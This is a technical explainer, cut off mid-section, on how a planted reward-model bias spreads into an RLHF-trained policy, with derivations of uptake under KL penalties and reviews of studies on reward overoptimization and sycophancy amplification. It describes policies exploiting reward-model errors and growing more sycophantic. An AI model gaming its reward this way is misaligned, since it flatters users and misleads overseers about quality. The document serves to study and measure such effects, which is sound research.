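# How a planted reward-model bias grows in the trained policy: uptake across training steps, KL divergence and reward-model size

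## What an uptake curve measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using judgements of its responses. Developers first train a reward model, a second model that scores responses to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. Sometimes an AI judge scores the responses instead. Either way, the score only approximates what people want, so training also moves the policy toward responses that are wrongly given high scores.

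Some of these errors are systematic, such as a higher score for longer or more flattering answers. To study how such a bias passes into a policy, an experimenter can deliberately add a known one, called a planted bias, to the reward model. Uptake is how much more often, or more strongly, the policy shows the favoured trait than the policy from a matched control run without the planted bias. An uptake curve plots uptake against a dose, which may be the length of training, the policy's distance from its starting point, or some property of the reward model.

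### From comparisons to scores

The usual training data for a reward model are prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links the scores r of two responses to the chance that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common reward-model design, a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single score. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. The function σ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means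 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only differences between scores matter, and a bias in a reward model is always a gap between responses.

The labels record which response won but not why, so biases can enter the reward model by accident. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed this in *Alignment Tampering*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that, on prompts containing "can you", its good responses tended to include the word "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Between responses with similar content, GPT-4.1 picked the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the "AI" response higher in 76.9% of such pairs, with an average score of 5.84 against 5.23.

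A planted version of the same thing makes a convenient running example. Take a word with no bearing on quality, say "overall", and suppose the starting model uses it in 10% of its responses. The biased reward model gives each response the score

r = q + b if the response contains "overall", and r = q otherwise,

where q is the score for everything else and b is the bias strength. With b = 1, the reward model in effect predicts that people will choose the response with "overall" 73% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal. In the accidental case of Hahm and colleagues the average gap was about 0.6, though it clearly varied from pair to pair, as it will in any reward model that has to learn its bias from data.

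### Training the policy

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older of the two common training algorithms. At each step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, predicts the score, and the advantage is the actual score minus the predicted one. PPO raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. To limit each update, a token stops contributing to the gradient once the ratio of its new to old probability passes a set limit in the desired direction.

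*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work), and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight responses tie on q and one of them contains "overall". Its advantage is about +2.6 and that of the others about −0.4, whatever the value of b, because b cancels in the division. Under GRPO, bias strength therefore matters only relative to the spread of the other scores in the group. If none of the responses in a group contain the word, or all of them do, the bonus has no effect. When 10% of responses contain "overall" at the start of training, 43% of groups of eight have none that do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general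 point that a group whose responses score alike contributes almost nothing to the update.

Both algorithms usually include a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. Training then maximizes

average reward − (1/λ) × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The optimization pressure is λ, and a larger λ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization toward high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same parametrization with a different letter. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty coefficient to 0.04, which is λ = 25. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, partly because rewards based on checkable answers are harder to exploit.

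An uptake curve should use the KL divergence between the current policy and the frozen reference policy. A training log may instead record the divergence between the current policy and the slightly older one that generated the batch, so it is worth checking which one is logged. PPO and GRPO compare those two policies to limit the size of each update. Their divergence stays small throughout a healthy run, so it is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved in total.

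### KL divergence in numbers

To compute KL(policy ‖ reference), draw responses from the policy, take for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If we look only at whether a response contains "overall", there are two outcomes and the sum is short. For a policy that has gone from 10% to 50%:

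0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so KL is not a true distance. But it behaves like a squared distance for small movements, so studies of overoptimization plot results against its square root, d.

| Share of responses with "overall" | KL from the 10% start (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.71 |
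| 90% | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 1.52 |

These figures are lower bounds on the whole policy's KL divergence, because the divergence between full distributions over responses can't be smaller than the divergence in one feature of those responses. A policy that uses "overall" half the time must therefore be at least 0.51 nats from its reference. If a log shows less, there is an error, and a likely cause is averaging the KL over tokens instead of summing it over the response.

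Best-of-N sampling applies a reward model without any training. The reference policy writes N responses and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. The model's weights stay the same, but the responses that come out follow a new distribution, and its KL has a well-known formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of reference responses that score below it. The ranks of ordinary samples are spread evenly over that range, while the rank of the best of N samples has density N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density over best-of-N samples is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and it equals log N − (N − 1)/N. This comes to 0.19 nats for N = 2, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000.

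Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. The bound is close when every individual response is improbable, which is normal for long text, but can be far off otherwise. In their example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. The KL would be limited in a similar way if a reward model scored only whether a response contained "overall" and broke ties at random. The KL between best-of-1,000 and the reference policy would then be 2.30 nats, while the formula gives 5.91.

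### The response needs a control

In the running example, the response is the share of outputs containing "overall", minus the same share in an otherwise identical run with b = 0. Skipping the subtraction can be badly misleading, because a raw rise in the keyword mixes the effect of the planted bonus with that of any correlation already present in the starting policy. Hahm and colleagues saw the share of outputs with "AI" go from 0.194 to 1.00 under PPO, and from 0.20 to 0.60 as best-of-N went from one sample to 16. But the share also rose when they ran best-of-N with outside reward models that had no bias toward the word. In their starting policy, the word was correlated with quality, so selecting for quality also selected for the word. When they removed that correlation, the amplification disappeared. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that optimization raises the rate of any trait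 that is positively correlated, under the starting policy, with an exponential weighting of the reward.

### Three kinds of dose

Exposure is the amount of training, measured in steps or in responses scored. Movement is the KL divergence from the reference policy. The remaining doses are properties of the reward model: its size, the amount of data it was trained on, and the bias strength b. Researchers have plotted results against all of these. They are different quantities, not interchangeable measures of optimization, so a curve can change shape when the horizontal axis changes.

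The shape of an uptake curve depends on whether uptake is plotted against training steps or KL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. If uptake rose at a constant rate per step, its curve against KL would therefore be steep at first and then flatten, and a reader might report that uptake was levelling off. How far a policy moves in a given number of steps also depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the policy itself. At the same step, the 6-billion-parameter policy of Gao and colleagues had moved less than their 1.2-billion-parameter one.

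KL is a better basis for comparing runs of one algorithm, but a poor one for comparing different algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimization. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL but no uptake, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL. KL is also an outcome of the run, and the planted bias itself contributes to it, whereas the experimenter chooses the steps, λ and b.

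Plotting uptake against a property of the reward model requires a separate reward model and policy run for each value. Gao and colleagues varied reward-model size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, training each model on 90,000 comparisons, and separately varied the amount of data with size fixed at 12 million parameters. Such a curve also depends on where each run is stopped. A stronger bonus may move the policy further in the same number of steps, so comparing uptake at equal steps can give a different result from comparing it at equal KL. In the penalized objective, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of the bias strength b is hard to interpret without the spread of the other scores and the penalty.

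### Three questions about the curve

*Does uptake level off below full expression?* It does if a larger dose stops raising the rate before every response shows the trait. The answer can depend on which kind of dose is increased. With a fixed penalty, the objective balances reward against KL, so a policy may stall at 70% however long it trains and still go higher under a larger λ or b. A sweep that ends while the rate is still rising can't show whether uptake levels off. Hahm and colleagues measured a rate of 0.60 at N = 16, but that was the last point in their sweep. The result does show that other features of the responses also affected which one was selected, because a reward model that scored only the word could have brought best-of-16 to as much as 97% from the same starting rate.

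Whether uptake appears to speed up before it slows depends on the vertical scale as much as the horizontal one. If each unit of dose triples the odds of the keyword, a rate that starts at 1% rises to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45%, 71% and 88%, which looks like a slow start followed by a surge. The same series is a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the keyword rate. Because the rate of a rare trait accelerates almost automatically as the trait spreads, it is more informative to check whether uptake also accelerates in log-odds.

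*Does the bias lower intended reward at equal KL?* Experiments usually approximate the intended reward with a gold reward, the score from a separate standard that the experimenter treats as the truth. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as this standard. When they trained against smaller reward models with no planted bias, the gold reward first rose and then fell, so a fall alone doesn't show that a planted bias did harm. The biased run has to be compared with its control at the same KL. The effect can't be determined from Hahm and colleagues' data, because they tied the keyword to quality by design and the two rose together. There is at least an arithmetical reason to expect some loss. Raising the rate of "overall" from 10% to 50% uses 0.51 nats of KL that could have gone toward better answers, which is a quarter of the total when the total KL is 2 nats but only about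 1% when it is 50.

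## Predicting the curve before training

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula that depends only on the reference policy, the reward and λ, so an experimenter can predict the uptake curve from samples of the starting model before training. Because real policies rarely reach this optimum, the prediction is most useful as a baseline. If a measured curve departs from it, at least one of a few assumptions has failed, and the kind of departure often shows which.

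### The ideal policy

Fix a prompt, and suppose training could set the probability π(y) of every response y freely. The problem is then to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/λ) Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the short derivation. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

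r(y) − (1/λ)(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + c = 0,

where the constant c enforces the constraint. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(λr) over responses from the reference policy. This is an exponential tilt: the ideal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Shapira and colleagues write λ as β, a letter that many other papers use for the penalty coefficient, 1/λ.

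For two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels and the odds between them change by a factor of exp(λ × reward gap), so even a small gap can have a large effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which stressful working conditions move raters' preference for one response over another from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the shifted labels exactly gives the favoured response a bonus of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. This bonus multiplies the response's odds by 1.13 at λ = 1 and by 3.3 at λ = 10.

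The starting odds also matter, because the tilt only multiplies them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability however high its reward. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually assigned nearly all of a pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

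### How the rate of a trait responds

Let g be any bounded feature of a response, such as whether it contains a keyword. Its average under the ideal policy is the reference average of g · exp(λr), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average gives the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

E_λ[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(λr)) / Z.

The theorem is exact for every λ. For a trait that is either present or absent, let p₀ be its starting rate, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(λr) over reference responses with and without it. The change in the rate is then

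p − p₀ = p₀(1 − p₀)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

So the trait spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. Because of the factor p₀(1 − p₀), the rate barely moves at first if the starting model almost always or almost never shows the trait. The same result is simpler in log-odds, which rise by exactly ln(m₁/m₀).

For small λ, exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr, and the change in the rate is approximately

λ · p₀(1 − p₀) · (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it).

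Under weak optimization, the direction depends only on the gap in mean reward, which Shapira and colleagues call the reward tilt. Measuring it takes only a batch of scored responses from the starting model.

Stronger optimization can reverse the direction of the change, because exp(λr) gives more and more weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example. Suppose every response with the trait scores 1, while 99% of those without it score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Responses with the trait then have a much higher mean reward, 1 against 0.05. If the trait starts at 50%, its rate under the ideal policy is 60% at λ = 0.5, 52% at λ = 1 and only 3% at λ = 2, where the rare responses that score 5 get most of the weight. A positive reward tilt therefore guarantees a rise only up to some value of λ, which can't be determined from the tilt alone.

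### The logistic prediction

Now suppose the proxy reward is r = q + bT, where q is quality, b is the bias strength, and T is 1 if the response has the trait and 0 otherwise. Assume that q has the same distribution in responses with and without the trait. Then every term in m₁ contains an extra factor of exp(λb), so m₁/m₀ = exp(λb) and

log-odds(p) = log-odds(p₀) + λb.

The predicted uptake curve is a straight line in log-odds against λ, with slope b, so the rate follows a logistic curve whatever the shape of the quality distribution. If b were 0, the rate would stay at p₀, so uptake is p − p₀.

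*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same curve for a reward of 1 or 0 and shows how much the λ required depends on the starting rate. Reaching 90% takes λ = 4.4 if 10% of the starting model's outputs earn the reward, but 2.2 if half of them do. With a planted bias, the same figures apply to λb. Two experiments with the same λ and b can therefore report very different uptake because their starting rates differ, even if their policies learn in the same way.

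To predict the KL divergence we need the shape of the quality distribution as well. Take q to be normal with variance σ². Because quality and trait are independent, the tilt acts on each separately. It moves the mean of q up by λσ² and leaves its variance unchanged, which costs λ²σ²/2 nats. The total is

KL = λ²σ²/2 + p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)].

The last two terms add up to the trait's own KL, the same two-outcome sum as in the earlier "overall" example. The bias's share of the KL budget is this sum divided by the total KL.

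The table gives values calculated for σ = 1, b = 1 and a starting rate of 5%, not measured in an experiment.

| λ | Trait rate | Trait's own KL (nats) | Total KL (nats) | Distance d | Bias's share of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 8% |
| 2 | 28% | 0.28 | 2.3 | 1.51 | 12% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.87 | 5.4 | 2.32 | 16% |
| 4 | 74% | 1.66 | 9.7 | 3.11 | 17% |
| 5 | 89% | 2.31 | 14.8 | 3.85 | 16% |

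The rate rises by about 8, 15, 23, 23 and 15 percentage points over the five steps. The slope of the rate against λ is b · p(1 − p), which is small for a rare trait because few responses receive the bonus. The slope is largest when the rate is 50% and shrinks again as the responses without the trait run out. The factor p(1 − p) produces both the early acceleration and the later saturation, even though the bonus is constant and the log-odds rise by exactly 1 at every step.

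In this example, the distance d grows by 0.7 to 0.8 per step, so the curve looks much the same plotted against d as against λ. Plotted against KL, it is steepest at the start and then flattens. The rate rises by about 14 points per nat over the first step and 3 over the last. If the starting rate were 1%, some acceleration would be visible even against KL.

The bias's share of KL rises and then falls, for a related reason. When λ increases slightly, the trait and quality add to KL in the ratio b²p(1 − p) to σ². At the start, the trait accounts for only 4.5% of the added KL. When half of the responses have the trait, it accounts for 20%, the maximum for b = σ. (With b = 2σ, the maximum would be 50%.) After that, the trait adds a smaller share, because its KL can never exceed −ln(p₀), a ceiling Dymetman derives. Here the ceiling is 3.0 nats, while the KL from quality keeps growing with λ².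 The trait's share of cumulative KL peaks at about 17% near λ = 3.8 and is below 6% by λ = 10.

At equal λ, the biased policy gains as much quality as a control policy, because the mean of q rises by λσ² with or without the bonus. But the bias also raises the KL, so the biased policy gains less quality at equal KL. At λ = 3, it has gained 3.00 units at a KL of 5.4 nats, where a control policy could have gained 3.28. The loss is about 8%, roughly half the bias's 16% share.

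### Where the assumptions fail

The prediction assumes that every response with the trait gets the same bonus, but a learned bonus varies. If the bonus is normally distributed with mean b and standard deviation τ, and its variation is unrelated to quality, the trait's log-odds rise by λb + λ²τ²/2. With b = 1, τ = 0.5 and λ = 4, the rise is 6 instead of 4, and a trait that starts at 5% reaches 96% instead of 74%. The curve then accelerates even in log-odds, although the policy's learning hasn't changed. Interpreting such acceleration requires first measuring how much the bonus varies, by scoring pairs of responses that differ only in the trait.

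Quality has to be independent of the trait. If responses with the trait are better or worse on average, the difference in mean quality adds to b, but a difference in spread changes the shape of the curve. Suppose the standard deviation of quality is 1 in ordinary responses but 0.9 in those with the trait, perhaps because the trait makes responses more formulaic. The log-odds then rise by λ − 0.095λ² when b = 1. A trait that starts at 5% peaks at about 42% near λ = 5.3 and falls back to 5% by about λ = 10.5. This modest difference in spread is enough to cause a milder version of the reversal that Shapira and colleagues describe.

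When scores have a maximum, uptake can level off far below full expression even if training works perfectly. An AI judge that marks out of ten, for example, can't add a bonus to a response that already has full marks. Dymetman proves that, for a reward of 0 or 1, the ideal policy at very large λ approaches the reference policy restricted to responses that earn the 1. Suppose half of all responses are good, 5% have the trait independently of quality, and the judge passes any response that is good or has the trait. Responses with the trait then make up 9.5% of those that pass, and more optimization against this judge can't raise the ideal policy above that share. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove a corresponding limit for best-of-N in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. If p is the share of good responses and the judge passes every good response and a fraction α of the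 bad ones, the share of good responses among those selected approaches p/(p + (1 − p)α).

Another common mistake is to apply the formula to an average over prompts. The tilt acts on each prompt separately, and an average of logistic curves is generally not logistic. If half the prompts start at 0.1% and half at 9.9%, the overall rate is 5%. At λb = 3, applying the formula to that overall rate gives 51%, but the true average is 35%, because the first group has only reached 2%. Estimating a starting rate for each prompt, or each type of prompt, and then averaging the predictions avoids this error, but it takes many samples per prompt when the trait is rare.

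The assumption that quality is normally distributed affects only the KL columns of the table, but it affects them a lot. At λ = 5, the ideal policy's average response is five standard deviations better than the starting model's. The starting model would produce a response that good about once in 3.5 million samples, so no ordinary batch of samples could confirm that quality is still normal that far out. Shapira and colleagues plotted reward scores for three prompts and saw varying degrees of skew. The budget shares at high λ are therefore best read as a guide to the shape of the curve, and measured KL is safer to use in a real experiment.

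### Can the policy reach the ideal?

A language model generates one token at a time with a limited set of parameters, so it may be unable to represent the tilted distribution. Dymetman notes that researchers suspect this even for a reward as simple as the presence of a word. His toy example has 27 possible three-token sequences and rewards those whose first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't directly match the last token to the first. At λ = 5 it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at λ = 10 it puts 97% on just one sequence. Nearly all its responses then have the rewarded trait, as the formula predicts, but it rarely produces most of the sequences that have that trait.

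A run with a planted bias can therefore match the predicted trait rate and still be far from the ideal policy. When the bonus is the only reward, the tilted policy has the lowest KL of all policies with the same trait rate, so a KL well above the prediction at the expected rate is one sign of this problem. Logging output diversity can also help detect it. Dymetman also found collapse at large λ when the toy policy could represent the target exactly, so being able to represent the ideal policy doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

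A useful check is available for how close a run has come. For any policy, the average reward minus the KL penalty equals

(1/λ) · [log Z − KL(policy ‖ ideal policy)].

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this identity to justify comparing training methods by their penalized reward. In the worked example at λ = 2, with initial mean quality set to 0, the best possible penalized reward is 1.14, so a run that stalls at 0.90 is about 0.48 nats from the ideal policy. For a real reward model, the experimenter can estimate Z by averaging exp(λr) over reference samples. This works at low pressure but becomes unreliable as λσ approaches 3, because a thousand samples contain only one or two responses more than three standard deviations above the mean.

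The penalty must be the usual one, KL(policy ‖ reference). *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for the reversed divergence, KL(reference ‖ policy), which isn't an exponential tilt. If the bonus is the only reward, with b = 1 and a starting rate of 5%, the rate at λ = 10 is 91% under the reversed penalty and 99.9% under the usual one. The share of responses without the trait shrinks much more slowly under the reversed penalty, roughly in proportion to 1/λ instead of exponentially. Xiao and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a wider family of penalties and show that only the usual KL produces an exponential tilt.

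Without a penalty, λ is infinite and the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring responses. The formula can still describe a run that stops before reaching that optimum. The experimenter picks the λ at which the reweighted reference samples show the same gain in reward as the trained policy, then compares the predicted trait rate with the measured one. This tests whether the trait has spread as much as the formula predicts for that gain in reward. The formula doesn't predict how many steps the policy needs to reach that gain, which depends on the training dynamics.

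### Tests of the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They used factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they instructed the model to agree with the user in 64 responses and to correct the user in another 64. They scored the responses with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this fraction was similar for all three reward models.

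Shapira and colleagues next split the prompts by the sign of this tilt and applied best-of-N to a separate language model. Sycophancy rose with N where the tilt was positive and fell where it was negative. The theory is slightly different for best-of-N because selection depends only on how responses rank. The change in a trait's rate is N · Cov_ref(T, u^(N−1)), where u is again a response's rank. This formula describes the sampling procedure itself and does not assume that training has reached an optimum, so the experiment tests the reward tilt more cleanly than a training run would. It tests only the direction of the changes, because they did not compare the size of the changes with a prediction.

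The measured tilt may also partly reflect style. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the agreeing responses higher for their encouraging tone. Their evidence on training is weaker still. An existing PPO-trained checkpoint was more sycophantic than the model it started from, but they did not train it against the reward models whose tilt they had measured. Most prompts in their data had a negative tilt, so a count of signs would have predicted a fall in sycophancy. The rise could come from a minority of prompts with large positive gaps, since the theorem depends on the average covariance, or from a difference between the reward models.

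The best test of the tilt under full reinforcement learning is *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained robot policies against reward models that score camera images and tracked how often the robot performed the right action on the wrong object. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer. Before training, the reward model's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for attempts that opened the wrong drawer, and 0.32 across all attempts. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above average, so the small-λ rule predicted that it would become more common, even though it scored below success. Its rate rose from 14% to 25%, but changed little in a control policy trained on true task completion.

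Luo and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. One set of tasks also showed that the prediction depends on which outcomes are compared. When the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, the starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target rather than with failures in general. Luo and colleagues compared the scores of those two outcomes and correctly predicted that decoy stacking would grow in one of three arrangements. It rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

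They tested the size of the effect in a more restricted case, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen model. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89. They set λ for each prediction to match the reward gain that training had reached, so the predictions were only partly made in advance. Rank correlation also measures only whether the order was right, so the predictions could still be consistently too large or too small. For full fine-tuning, they describe the tilt as a first-order approximation, because training can create behaviour that the starting policy did not have.

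For language models, the evidence therefore supports the predicted direction of the logistic curve but not yet its slope. To test the slope directly, one could train policies at several values of λ or b and check whether the log-odds rise by λb. *PoEM* (2026) previews a reward differently, by combining policies that already exist for other rewards, but it does not test whether this predicts unintended effects such as rare failures. For a rare planted trait, scoring a batch of reference samples is therefore the more practical starting point.

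## What reward overoptimization curves say about a planted bias

An overoptimization curve plots gold reward against the distance d, and it typically rises to a peak and then falls. Researchers have published many such curves but few uptake curves, so it would be useful if overoptimization curves could show how a planted bias grows. In the logistic model of the previous section, a harmless bias slows the growth of gold reward but never reverses it, and a harmful one causes at most a temporary dip. This mostly contradicts the idea that a planted bias should make the fall start sooner, even though reward-model biases seem to cause the fall.

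### The original curves

Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues had their gold model label pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained the smaller proxy reward models on these labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. They then shifted the gold reward to average 0 for the starting policy and scaled it to a variance of 1. Two formulas fitted the results:

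best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and each method has its own α and β. Roughly, α describes how fast the gain grows and β how fast it erodes. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives the peaks.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
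| KL at which the gain is back to zero | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

(One caption in the original gives the maximum best-of-N score as α/(2β), which is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For reinforcement learning, the peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, so a small error in the fit can put the peak far from its true position. Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore gave later and higher peaks. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with size.

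Both formulas are empirical. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix that, but that version extrapolated worse.

The curves are also averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score fell and then rose as the number of samples increased, while the proxy score never fell. Best-of-10 picked "A sponge" (gold score 0.48), best-of-100 picked an answer about tornadoes (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 picked one about potholes (0.55).

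### What moved the peak and what did not

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning look much more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score instead of KL, so much of the difference between them comes from how much KL each uses to reach a given proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to match best-of-N's gold score, but it peaked at a higher gold score.

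The KL penalty acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL but didn't change the gold reward at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their hyperparameters. They also found that a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without a measurable gain in gold reward. The extra proxy score must come from something the reward model rewards and the gold model doesn't, and a planted trait is an obvious candidate. Uptake may therefore not depend only on the KL reached, even if gold reward does.

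Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less from optimization. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it can't show a trend.

Proxy scores were harder to predict than gold scores. They grew roughly in proportion to d, but curved enough that a straight line fitted poorly, and the fitted curves underestimated them at high KL. These poor fits are a good reason to measure uptake by counting the trait directly rather than inferring it from the proxy score, even though that score includes the planted bonus.

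Later work found similar curves for direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, and with weak KL penalties it often peaked within the first quarter of a pass through the data.

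The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL on these win rates. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-N form, fit about as well, so a good fit to one formula is weak evidence against the other. Rafailov and colleagues also found that response length explained more of the change in a response's probability in smaller models and under tighter KL budgets. This suggests that a policy with little room to change relies more on simple traits.

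### How much gain the comparisons can support

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance, whatever their size. More data raised the gold scores, but α and β followed no clean trend. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the best achievable gain in gold reward grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

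Their theory assumes that each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction ρ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Two limits then apply.

The first limit comes from the KL budget. A policy within K nats of the reference policy gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 in quality for every t > 0, and the tightest of these bounds is σ√(2K). The ideal policy of the previous section reaches this limit if and only if its reward is quality alone. In that case its KL divergence is K = λ²σ²/2 nats and it gains λσ², which equals σ√(2K).

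The data set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy has no information about any others. At best it can pick the best relevant response among those 2M, which is worth at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2ρM)). Combining the two gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2ρM)}).

A simple procedure comes within a constant factor of this bound. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses to rank them completely. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant ones and returns the best. Aouad and colleagues prove that noisy labels don't change the form of the law but can lower the constant. The useful KL budget grows only with log M, so doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 nats.

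The theorem describes the best possible gain and does not include a decline. Its proxy reward is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, and a policy optimized against it earns, on average, exactly the gold reward the proxy predicts. Overoptimization therefore requires a reward model that departs from this ideal, as a model with a planted bias does by design.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold gain. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a linear fit in √M and 57.1% for one in M. The result hardly changed when they replaced best-of-N with exponential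 reweighting of the same 8,192 responses.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, which is statistically indistinguishable from the √log M fit, although √log M fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The amount and variety of data also grew together, because every prompt contributed 300 comparisons and the smallest dataset covered only two prompts.

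Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, which is a larger gap for this report. They also used the best N for each proxy, so their fits test the effect of M, not the joint law in M and K. Their result is best used as a rough ceiling on the quality gains a trained policy can achieve, including a policy with a planted bias.

### A harmless bias slows the gains

Gao and colleagues sort the causes of overoptimization using a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target:

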